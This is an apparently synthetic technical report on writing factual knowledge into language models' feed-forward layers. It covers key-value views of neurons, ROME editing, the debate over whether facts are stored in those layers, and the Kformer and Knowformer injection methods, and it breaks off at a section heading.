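# Injecting external knowledge into the feed-forward weights of a language model

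## What a feed-forward layer computes and what it means to write into it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Whatever it can state about the world, such as the capital of France, depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Training data stop at some date. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's technical report on the model of that name, its pretraining data end on 4 January 2026. Later events are therefore missing from its weights, as are companies' private files and most of the contents of specialist databases. Knowledge injection loosely refers to methods that add such material after training. The methods described below write it into the model's feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. Many researchers regard these layers as the model's store of facts, though there is evidence for and against this view.

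### The running vector

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and passes this vector through a stack of transformer blocks. In Muse Glimmer, $d$ is 6,656 and there are 52 blocks.

A block has two parts. Its attention layer combines the vectors at different positions in the text, and so carries information from one token to another. Its feed-forward layer (FFN, also called the MLP) works on the vector at a single position and uses nothing else. Both parts add their result to the vector they started from. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write this as two additions:

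$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{FFN}(h')$$

Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last block, one more matrix turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token. (Models also rescale the vector before each layer, which the equations omit.) If injection makes one feed-forward layer add something new at one position, the addition stays in the total, and every later layer receives it unless a layer in between cancels it.

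### From matrices to neurons

The classic feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $f$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\, f(W_{\text{up}}\, x)$$

$W_{\text{up}}$ turns the $d$ numbers into a longer list, and $W_{\text{down}}$ turns that list back into $d$ numbers. The original transformer used ReLU for $f$, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

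The same computation looks different if one pairs row $i$ of $W_{\text{up}}$ with column $i$ of $W_{\text{down}}$, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, did. Call the row $k_i$ and the column $v_i$. Then

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

Each pair of a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ is a neuron. The key determines which inputs activate the neuron, because the product $k_i \cdot x$ is large when $x$ points in roughly the same direction as $k_i$. The activation $a_i$ determines how much of $v_i$ the neuron adds to the output.

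Take a layer with two neurons and two dimensions, with ReLU as $f$:

- neuron 1 has key vector (1, −1) and value vector (4, 0);
- neuron 2 has key vector (0, 3) and value vector (−1, 1).

For the input (2, 1), neuron 1's activation is 2 − 1 = 1 and neuron 2's is 3. The output is 1 × (4, 0) + 3 × (−1, 1) = (1, 3), and adding it to the running vector changes that vector from (2, 1) to (3, 4). For the input (1, 2), neuron 1 gets −1, which ReLU sets to zero, and neuron 2 gets 6. The output is 6 × (−1, 1) = (−6, 6).

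Real layers mix far more neurons. The model that Geva and colleagues studied had 4,096 in each of its 16 layers, and a typical piece of text activated between 10% and 50% of them, so every output blended hundreds of value vectors. A single value vector can also contribute to the outputs for many unrelated inputs, which causes much of the trouble with editing.

Current models mostly use a gated version of the layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several, and the one called SwiGLU is now the most widely adopted, according to *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up these layers. *QuLoC* (2026), a paper on compressing them, gives the formula for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models:

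$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\, x)\right]$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU, $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. The layer now has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the total size the same. The gated layer still predicted missing text slightly better (a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677, where lower is better). Shazeer does not explain the improvement.

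The output of a gated layer is still a sum over neurons, but each neuron's activation is now $a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's rows in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. These two vectors replace the single key vector. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that when $x$ aligns with $g_i$ but points against $u_i$, the activation is strongly negative and the neuron subtracts its value vector, which a ReLU neuron cannot do. Adding a neuron to a gated layer therefore requires choosing two input vectors and making sure the activation has the intended sign.

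Gated layers also take up a larger share of some models. Geva and colleagues counted $8d^2$ feed-forward weights and $4d^2$ attention weights per block in the original design, so two-thirds of the weights were feed-forward. In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, each block has three feed-forward matrices of 6,656 by 19,968, which works out to about 20.7 billion of the 25.16 billion weights across all blocks, or 82%. Very large models often split each feed-forward layer into many smaller networks called experts and use a few of them per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Changing one expert in such a model directly affects only the tokens that the model sends to it.

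### Two meanings of "key"

Researchers who edit facts usually mean something else by "key". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the editing method ROME, treats $W_{\text{down}}$ alone as the memory. The key is the whole list of activations for one input, $f(W_{\text{up}}\, x)$, and the value is the layer's whole output for that input. Meng and colleagues note that this differs from the per-neuron view, and that neither sense is related to the "keys" and "values" inside attention layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), a paper about software for inspecting edits, compares the two readings. A layer has as many keys as neurons on the per-neuron reading but infinitely many on the other, since every new input can produce a new list of activations.

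This report distinguishes a *key vector*, which consists of a neuron's input weights, from an *activation key*, which is the full list of activations for an input. In the small example, the key vectors are (1, −1) and (0, 3) for every input, while the activation key is (1, 3) for the input (2, 1) and (0, 6) for the input (1, 2). Other terms also vary between papers. *LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2025) uses "knowledge vector" for a row of $W_{\text{down}}$, which is not a value vector because it holds the weights from all neurons into one output number.

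The choice of view affects how one makes an edit. Suppose the output for (2, 1) should change from (1, 3) to (5, 3), while the output for (1, 2) should stay at (−6, 6). Thinking neuron by neuron, an editor might pick neuron 2, since it is the more active, and change its value vector to (1/3, 1). That gives (5, 3) but also changes the output for (1, 2) to (2, 6). Thinking in activation keys, the editor looks for a new $W_{\text{down}}$ that sends the key (1, 3) to (5, 3) and still sends the key (0, 6) to (−6, 6). The only matrix that does both keeps neuron 2's value vector and changes neuron 1's to (8, 0). Changing neuron 1 doesn't affect the output for (1, 2) because its activation for that input is zero. In a real layer the activation keys overlap, and the closed formula that Meng and colleagues derived for this problem generally spreads the change over many columns of $W_{\text{down}}$.

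### Three things called injection

The material to inject may be plain text or fact triples. Each triple has a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). A knowledge graph is a collection of such triples, with entities as nodes and relations as edges.

The simplest way to use either is retrieval into the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. Software searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question and pastes them in front of it. In *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, a survey of methods that store new knowledge in parameters, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) note that retrieval requires more computation as the amount of pasted text grows. They still prefer it for tasks that need exact quotation, a traceable source or the deletion of a single item, because these are hard once the text is stored in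 weights.

Methods that do write into the feed-forward layer differ in how long the new numbers stay there and whether the old ones are kept. The small layer above can illustrate all of these methods, with the same target output of (5, 3) for the input (2, 1).

**Temporary entries** last for one question. The system computes an extra key vector and value vector, adds them to the layer as if they were one more neuron, and discards them after producing the answer. In the example layer, a third neuron with key vector (1, −1) and value vector (4, 0) would add (4, 0) to the output for the input (2, 1) and nothing for (1, 2).

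**Added weights** stay next to the original ones, and an operator can remove them later. The extra neuron could stay in the layer, but more often the addition is a low-rank adapter (LoRA). This is a correction to a weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $B$ is the column (4, 0) and $A$ is the row (1, 0), the product adds 4 to one entry of $W_{\text{down}}$, and the value vector of neuron 1 becomes (8, 0). One $W_{\text{down}}$ in Muse Glimmer has 133 million entries, while an adapter of rank 16 (matrices 16 numbers thin) for it would need only about 426,000. Adapters are usually trained, but Huang and colleagues also describe Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network turns a document into adapters for the $W_{\text{down}}$ matrices in a single pass.

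**Changes to existing weights** overwrite the original numbers. A knowledge edit does this for one or more chosen facts, and here it would replace (4, 0) with (8, 0). Further training of selected old weights, which Wang and colleagues call "implanting", also overwrites them.

All of these give the same output for the input (2, 1), so testing the answer alone cannot distinguish them. Afterwards, however, the temporary entry is gone by the next question, the adapter can be removed on request, and the overwritten value is lost unless somebody kept a copy. An operator can also easily turn an adapter into a change of existing weights by adding $BA$ into $W$ and saving the sum. After that merge, no separate object remains to inspect or remove, and Huang and colleagues exclude ordinary fine-tuning of a whole model from their survey for this reason. Claims about "injection" in general deserve some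 suspicion, because evidence that a temporary entry does no lasting harm doesn't show that an edit is also harmless.

### Scoring an edit

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the four scores that most editing studies use in some form. Meng and colleagues illustrate their method by editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, and the same example shows what each score measures.

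| Score | Example prompt after the edit | Counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The Space Needle is in the city of | Paris |
| Generalisation | Which city would a visitor to the Space Needle travel to? | Paris |
| Locality | The Colosseum is in the city of | whatever the model answered before the edit |
| Portability | In which country is the Space Needle? | France |

Reliability uses the edit's own prompts, generalisation uses paraphrases of them, and portability uses questions whose answers depend on the changed fact, including ones that use another name for the subject or reverse the relation. Each of these scores is the share of prompts for which the model's most probable answer is the intended one. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts for which the edited model gives the same answer as the original model, whether or not that answer is correct, so an edit that happens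 to correct an unrelated mistake lowers the score.

Whoever builds the test decides which facts count as unrelated to the edit. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, a request for a famous tower in Seattle may look unrelated, but the model should no longer answer "the Space Needle". The names of the scores also vary. Meng and colleagues report efficacy, paraphrase and specificity, and on one of their benchmarks specificity is accuracy on an unrelated fact, measured against the truth rather than the model's answer before the edit. Benz and colleagues use "specificity" for what the table calls locality, and "locality" for an edit that changes few weights. Ren and colleagues complain that many studies leave out portability. They also add tests of mathematical reasoning, because a model could do well on all four scores and still have become worse at arithmetic.

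The number of edits matters as much as the choice of score. In single editing, researchers change one fact, score the model, and restore the original weights before trying the next fact. In sequential editing, they apply each new edit to the already edited model, so the original model $f^0$ becomes $f^1$ after one edit and $f^t$ after $t$ edits. Keeping a deployed model up to date is a case of sequential editing.

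The small layer shows why that case is harder. After the edit that gave neuron 1 the value vector (8, 0), the input (3, 0), whose activation key is (3, 0), produces (24, 0) instead of (12, 0). A second edit to $W_{\text{down}}$ can restore the (12, 0), but then either the first edit fails or the output for (1, 2) changes, because two value vectors cannot produce three independently chosen outputs. A layer with 19,968 neurons has many more value vectors to adjust, but also far more inputs whose outputs should stay the same. Ren and colleagues compute reliability after $t$ edits over all $t$ of them, so an early edit that a later one has overwritten counts as a failure.

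## Whether facts are located in feed-forward layers

The usual argument for writing facts into feed-forward layers is that models already keep their facts there. It has four steps:

1. Neurons in these layers respond to recognisable patterns in text.
2. A few particular neurons are responsible for any given fact.
3. If noise hides the subject of a question from the model, restoring the middle layers' activations at the subject's name brings back the right answer.
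4. So the way to change a fact is to change the weights in those layers.

Later researchers have mostly disputed what the experiments behind this argument mean, rather than the measurements themselves. The conclusion has fared worst.

### Neurons that respond to patterns

Geva and colleagues picked 10 neurons at random from each of the 16 layers of a model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most, and a graduate student looked for patterns shared by at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the sentence beginnings. In the lower nine layers, most patterns were superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, patterns more often concerned meaning, such as being about television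 shows.

The value vectors fit this picture less well. Geva and colleagues converted each vector into scores for every token in the vocabulary, then checked whether the top token matched the next word in the text that most activated the corresponding neuron. It almost never did in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still small. The test may not suit the lower layers, whose vectors may encode information differently from the output. Even so, in at least 68% of cases, the top token of a layer's output was not the top token of any neuron in that layer.

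None of this involves fact triples. A neuron that detects text about television shows could help a model recall who starred in one, or it could just make the word "episode" more likely.

### Neurons for particular facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts directly. They used BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __", they scored each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value $\bar a_i$ and adding up the effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

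$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\, \bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons that scored highly across most phrasings of the same fact. Over 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. That average is partly a product of the method, which adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average fell between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

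Dai and colleagues found that setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being active had almost no effect. They also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding (its input vector) from these neurons' value vectors and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of attempts, compared with none when they edited random neurons. So the neurons affect the model's answer, but the right answer keeps most of its probability without them.

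Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They found one BERT neuron associated with "this" and "that" and another with "these" and "those". These neurons were about as localised as the neurons for facts and were in the same upper layers. Silencing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which isn't plural but tends to appear with plural nouns. It changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

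The grammar result shows that the search finds neurons for many kinds of regularity, so finding some for a fact is weak evidence of a special store of facts. Facts could still be stored in these layers, since one layer could hold both facts and grammar.

Niu and colleagues also tested whether edits behave like knowledge. They used ROME, which rewrites $W_{\text{down}}$ in one layer, to make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada. The model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy, though this is a harsh test because Rome really is the capital of Italy. In a cleaner example, they edited the model to send people with a toothache to a lawyer, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Meng and colleagues had already conceded part of this, writing that a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, so changing both takes two edits. If so, the layer holds one-way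 associations between names, and the dispute is partly about whether to call them knowledge.

### Tracing an answer through the layers

The best-known evidence comes from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues applied to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. For each fact they ran the model three times:

- on the normal prompt, saving all activations;
- with random noise added to the subject's embeddings, so that the model usually lost the answer;
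- with the same noise, but with one saved activation put back.

If restoring an activation makes the right answer more likely, that activation carried information the model needed. The noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single running vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

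They then froze the feed-forward outputs in their noisy state while restoring the running vector. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, so the recovery had depended on the feed-forward layers above. Freezing attention had no comparable effect.

From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers recognise a subject and add what the model has learned about it to the running vector, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. They then used ROME to edit facts at different places in the model. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best around layer 18, which they took as confirmation of their proposal.

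### Where edits work

The match holds on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether it also holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already produced correctly, and edited each one at nine layers. They then compared the success of each edit with the strength of the trace for the same fact at the same layer. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise.

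If editing worked by replacing a stored fact, facts that traced strongly to layer 6 should have been easier to edit at layer 6. They were slightly harder to edit there (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, although many facts traced to layers far from the one being edited.

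Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to see whether the connection would appear. They erased facts, strengthened them, and trained the model to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. This last task closely resembles the tracing experiment. The trace was most useful there, but it explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success.

They accept that tracing revealed the importance of the subject's last token, but they think it shows where information appears as the model runs, which is a different question from where an intervention would change it. To explain why edits work in layers that tracing did not identify, they suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers. It also fits how the residual stream works, since a large enough addition from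 one layer can outweigh the others.

An example from Benz and colleagues looks like this kind of override. In unedited GPT-2 XL, the first word of "South Africa" became the leading candidate for Elon Musk's birthplace at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" led from layer 24. They also found that the layer a trace identifies can depend on the wording of the prompt. The Eiffel Tower's location traced to layer 12, 16 or 20 across three phrasings. These cases are few and hand-picked, but they make it hard to conclude from one trace where a fact is stored.

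Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, make a more general objection. They developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given location in a model, and gave an example in which the best edits at random locations worked as well as aligning the full model. A successful edit is therefore little or no evidence that its location encoded the behaviour beforehand. This removes much of the support that ROME's success seemed to give the claim that feed-forward layers store facts.

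### The part that attention plays

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information from the subject and relation reaches the final prediction. They found that attention usually extracts the answer from the subject's vector. Each attention layer is made up of separate units called heads, and the heads that extract the answer often store links between subjects and answers in their own weights. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) breaks this step down further. For a prompt of the form "… plays the sport of", some heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of that subject's attributes. Others attend to the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers of the right kind, such as various sports. The model predicts the right answer because both groups of heads raise its score.

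Defenders of feed-forward editing can accept most of this. In *PMET*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) ran 1,209 factual statements through GPT-J and measured how much each attention and feed-forward layer changed the vector at the last token. After layer 15, the feed-forward changes stabilized, while attention kept changing the vector. They inferred that attention mainly holds general routines for extracting knowledge and only a small amount of factual knowledge, so it needs no update when a fact changes. Their editing method computes the desired change for both kinds of layer but writes only the feed-forward part into the weights. It beat the best earlier method by 3.3% on one benchmark and 0.4% on another. Their inference is indirect because it assumes that similar vectors contain similar knowledge. Good editing scores can't confirm it, for the reason Wang and Veitch give.

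### Newer models

Most of the founding experiments used models from 2022 or earlier. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and Llama models showed the familiar pattern of strong effects in early feed-forward layers. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the strongest effects were in early attention layers. Freezing those attention layers in their noisy state had little effect, which seemed to contradict the trace. Choe and colleagues attributed this to the freezing test not suppressing attention properly. They then deleted the outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time instead, and attention again had the stronger effect in the Qwen models.

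This is a problem for anyone who assumes that facts are located in the same places in Qwen as in GPT-2, but it may not show that Qwen stores facts in attention. Early attention also combines the parts of a name at the name's last token, so deleting that attention could prevent the model from identifying whom the question is about.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers the subject's vector must pass through for the model to recall a fact. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they replaced the vectors entering some layers with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the Merkel information at those layers. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and the answer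 was usually available by the early-to-middle layers. Most facts also had at least one alternative route, longer and deeper than the normal one. Because the method treats each block as a unit, it can't separate feed-forward storage from attention.

Hochman and colleagues use this to explain the results of Hase and colleagues. An edit succeeds when it changes a stage that the subject's vector has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there. Their two models are small by current standards, and it is still unknown whether the separate experts in a model like DeepSeek-V4 hold separate facts.

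Besides recalling facts, feed-forward layers affect how a model finds information in its prompt. In *More Than Memory*, Yang (2026) had four models, up to Qwen3.5-9B, look for information in a long prompt while the output of one feed-forward layer at a time was multiplied by a factor from 0 to 2. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, removing the last feed-forward layer's output improved retrieval and doubling it made retrieval worse. About 60% of layers changed role between questions that repeated the wording of the prompt and questions that didn't. Editing a feed-forward layer may therefore affect how a model reads a document as well as what it remembers.

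In *MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026), a team at Apple built models whose feed-forward layers can do little except act as memory. Each of these layers sees only the current token's embedding and none of the surrounding text, so a table of precomputed outputs can replace it. The layers mattered more for tasks that depend on recall than for reasoning. But the design performed worse than an ordinary transformer, and came close only when some feed-forward layers regained access to context. This suggests that ordinary feed-forward layers do something useful that a table with a fixed output for each token can't.

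### How many facts a layer can hold

Theorists have studied the simpler question of how many associations a layer of a given size could store if it did nothing else. Here each subject and answer is a vector, and the layer recalls a fact if its output for the subject scores the right answer above all others. Picking one answer out of $F$ takes about $\log_2 F$ bits, so $F$ facts take about $F \log_2 F$ bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow in proportion to $F \log F$.

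Both simple matrices and feed-forward layers come close to this limit. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that a feed-forward layer with $m$ neurons of width $d$ can store on the order of $md$ associations, ignoring logarithmic factors. A single $d \times d$ matrix stores on the order of $d^2$. For the single matrix, *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) gives an exact threshold when the vectors are random and every subject has its own answer:

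$$\frac{p \log p}{d^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

For Muse Glimmer, which has a width of 6,656, $p$ is about 1.55 million associations using natural logarithms. The matrix has 44 million weights, or roughly 29 per association.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives formulas for setting a feed-forward layer's weights to store a chosen set of facts without training. The number of parameters grows at the optimal rate with the number of facts, but one of the better constructions needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an ordinarily trained layer storing the same number of facts.

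These results show that feed-forward layers can store many facts. They don't show that trained models use the layers this way, since real layers also have to process grammar and context, and the vectors that represent real subjects are not random. The results also don't show that only feed-forward layers have this capacity, because attention layers contain large matrices too, though they have fewer weights overall.

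### What each method needs

The evidence that facts can be written into feed-forward layers is much stronger than the evidence that they are stored there. Most injection methods require only that facts can be written there.

| Operation | Claim it needs | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary entry or added neuron | Can be written | The layer's output at that point can change the answer |
| Adapter | Can be written | Training can find a correction that gives the new answer |
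| ROME edit | Can be written | The subject has a distinctive activation key, and the new output outweighs what other layers add |
| Knowledge-neuron edit | Stored | The chosen neurons carry the old answer |
| Training some weights while protecting others | Stored, at least roughly | The trainer can tell which weights existing knowledge depends on |
| Deleting a fact | Stored | The editor has found every route to the fact |

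ROME's inventors chose which layer to edit because they believed that facts were stored there, but the method also works on facts that don't seem to be. Deleting a fact is much harder. Dai and colleagues set the value vectors of 20 neurons linked to places of birth to zero, and BERT's perplexity on such facts, a measure of how badly it predicts them, roughly doubled from 1,450 to 2,996. On other relations it rose by only 1.1%. BERT had become worse at producing birthplaces, but some may still be recoverable if it has alternative routes to them, like those Hochman and colleagues found in newer models.

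## Adding retrieved text or graph knowledge as temporary entries

Temporary entries work whether or not the model stores its own facts in its feed-forward layers. The injected facts stay in a search index or knowledge graph outside the model, and software converts the relevant ones into entries for each question.

Kformer adds sentences as temporary entries, Knowformer adds part of a graph, and LoReC adds graph data that is already in the model's prompt. All three papers report higher scores, but most of the gains are small. The one very large gain, on the PIQA test, probably comes from an abnormally low baseline.

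### From a sentence to a neuron

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Kformer*, worked with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions. For each question, their system takes four steps:

1. Retrieve: a keyword search finds candidate sentences. The system compares each candidate's average token embedding with the question's and keeps the $N$ best matches.
2. Embed: the average of a sentence's token embeddings becomes a single vector $s$ of $d$ numbers.
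3. Project: two trained matrices turn $s$ into a key vector $\phi_k = W_k s$ and a value vector $\phi_v = W_v s$. Every layer that receives entries has its own pair of matrices.
4. Join: the system appends the new key vectors to the layer's own key vectors, does the same with the value vectors, and runs the layer as usual.

The second step discards word order, so "Anna taught Ben" and "Ben taught Anna" produce practically the same vector. An entry therefore represents something closer to a topic than to a fact triple.

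The function $f$ acts on each neuron's number separately. The enlarged layer therefore computes its old output plus one term for each sentence:

$$\mathrm{FFN}'(x) = \mathrm{FFN}(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x\cdot\phi_{k,j})\,\phi_{v,j}$$

For the input $x = (2,1)$ and one entry with $\phi_k = (1,-1)$ and $\phi_v = (0,3)$, the product $x\cdot\phi_k$ is 2 − 1 = 1. ReLU leaves it at 1, and the entry adds (0, 3). The two-neuron layer used earlier gave (1, 3) for this input, so the output becomes (1, 6). For the input (1, 2), the product is −1, ReLU turns it into zero, and the entry adds nothing.

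RoBERTa uses a smoother function called GELU, which gives about 0.84 for 1 and −0.16 for −1. With GELU, the same entry would add roughly (0, 2.52) for the first input and (0, −0.48) for the second, so an irrelevant sentence still has a small effect.

Injecting the same projected vectors into attention has a different effect because attention weights must add up to one. If two existing items have weights of ½ each and a new item arrives with an equal score, all three get ⅓, so the old items lose a third of their influence. Feed-forward activations don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the layer's original neurons contribute exactly what they did before. This holds only for the first layer that receives entries, because the layers above it get a changed input and their original neurons may respond differently.

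### What Kformer gained

Yao and colleagues tested two kinds of knowledge. For Social IQA, which asks about everyday social situations, they turned triples from a graph called ATOMIC into sentences. For MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, they retrieved passages from textbooks. They injected entries into the top three of RoBERTa-base's 12 layers. The table gives accuracy in percent on the development and test questions.

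| Method | Social IQA, dev | Social IQA, test | MedQA, dev | MedQA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base alone | 72.26 | 69.26 | 31.28 | 27.41 |
| Knowledge in the prompt | – | 67.22 | 31.76 | 29.77 |
| Knowledge in attention | 72.10 | – | 31.70 | 27.37 |
| Kformer | 72.82 | 71.10 | 33.02 | 30.01 |

The prompting result for Social IQA comes from an earlier system's entry on a public leaderboard, while Yao and colleagues ran the MedQA comparison themselves. With the larger version of RoBERTa, Kformer raised the Social IQA test score from 77.12% to 78.68%. The prompt-based system scored 78.00% on the same test but did better than Kformer on the development questions, 79.53% to 79.27%.

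Kformer improves on RoBERTa alone, but its advantage over putting the text into the prompt is much less certain. Yao and colleagues list 12,723 test questions for MedQA, but this looks like the total of all three splits, which would leave 1,273 for the test. Kformer's 0.24-point lead on the test would then amount to three questions. Guessing would score 25% on MedQA's four-option questions, and none of these systems did much better.

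The comparison with attention favours feed-forward layers more consistently. Injecting knowledge into attention did no better than RoBERTa alone on Social IQA or the MedQA test. But the comparison covered only one attention design, whose scores differed from Kformer's by one to three points at most, so it can't show that attention is unsuitable in general.

The best layers depended on the benchmark. Injecting into layers 7 to 9 gave the best MedQA scores (34.04% on the development set and 30.32% on the test set) but the worst Social IQA score (72.10%, slightly below no injection). Injecting into layers 4 to 6 helped little or did harm. Using all 12 layers helped, but less than using the top three. Yao and colleagues take this as support for Geva and colleagues' finding that higher layers hold more information about meaning. The Social IQA scores differ by at most 0.72 points, or 14 questions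 out of 1,954, which is a weak basis for choosing a layer.

Accuracy rose with more retrieved text up to 15 sentences for Social IQA and 20 passages for MedQA, then fell as more irrelevant material was included. Yao and colleagues saw the capacity to use this much text as an advantage over prompts, because RoBERTa's input could fit only about ten textbook passages. Current models accept far longer prompts, so that advantage has mostly disappeared.

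An entry's activation also shows how strongly the model used it. One Social IQA question describes a man who has filed for divorce and asks what he wants to do next. RoBERTa chose "get himself a lawyer", while Kformer correctly chose "separate from his wife". Kformer's most active entries included sentences about finding a new place to live and moving on with life, as well as one about other people wanting to go for a drink. Yao and colleagues picked this example because Kformer got it right, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it works this way.

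### Replacing sentences with a graph

Knowformer (Zhang et al., 2024) takes knowledge from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday associations with about 2 million concepts, and injects it into FLAN-T5, a family of models from Google.

Graphs contain a lot of irrelevant material. In *Graph Neural Prompting with Large Language Models*, Tian, Song and colleagues (2023) pasted ConceptNet triples into the prompt of the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5-XXL. Its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, fell from 76.8% to about 60%. For a question about guessing a baby's eye colour, the retrieved graph linked "babies" to "family", "record" and "genealogy", which pointed to the right answer, but it also contained irrelevant words such as "round" and "nursery".

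Their own method, GNP, uses a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each concept's vector using its neighbours' vectors. GNP condenses the graph into one vector and puts it before the question as a soft prompt, which is a vector placed where a word would normally go. Zhang and colleagues used GNP as their main baseline.

Knowformer begins by building one small graph for each question. *Question-guided Knowledge Graph Re-scoring and Injection for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2024; code on GitHub under EchoDreamer) explains that earlier systems built a separate graph for each answer option. A generative model sees all the options together, so Knowformer builds its graph from the question and every option. For example, one question asks what frilled sharks and angler fish are known as, given that they live far beneath the surface of the ocean. The starting concepts include "deep_sea",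 from the correct option "Deep sea animals", and "long", from the wrong option "Long Sea Fish", so the graph also contains associations for wrong answers.

To deal with this, Knowformer scores each edge by its relevance to the question. The scores influence graph attention, a kind of graph neural network that weights some of a concept's neighbours more than others. Suppose a concept has one relevant neighbour with the vector (1, 0) and two irrelevant ones with (0, 1). A plain average gives (0.33, 0.67), which comes mostly from the irrelevant neighbours. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give (0.8, 0.2). An additional global node gathers information from the whole graph.

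Two projectors then turn the graph's vectors into key vectors and value vectors for the feed-forward layer, as in Kformer. Kformer's projectors start with random numbers, so at first they add random vectors to a model that already works. Knowformer starts its projectors at zero instead, so injection doesn't change the model's behavior at the start of training.

In the additive formula, setting all the $\phi_v$ to zero is enough for this. The keys should not be zero as well. The training signal for the value projector is proportional to $f(x\cdot\phi_k)$, and the signal for the key projector is proportional to $\phi_v$. If both projectors started at zero, both signals would be zero and neither projector could change.

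### Scores on four tests

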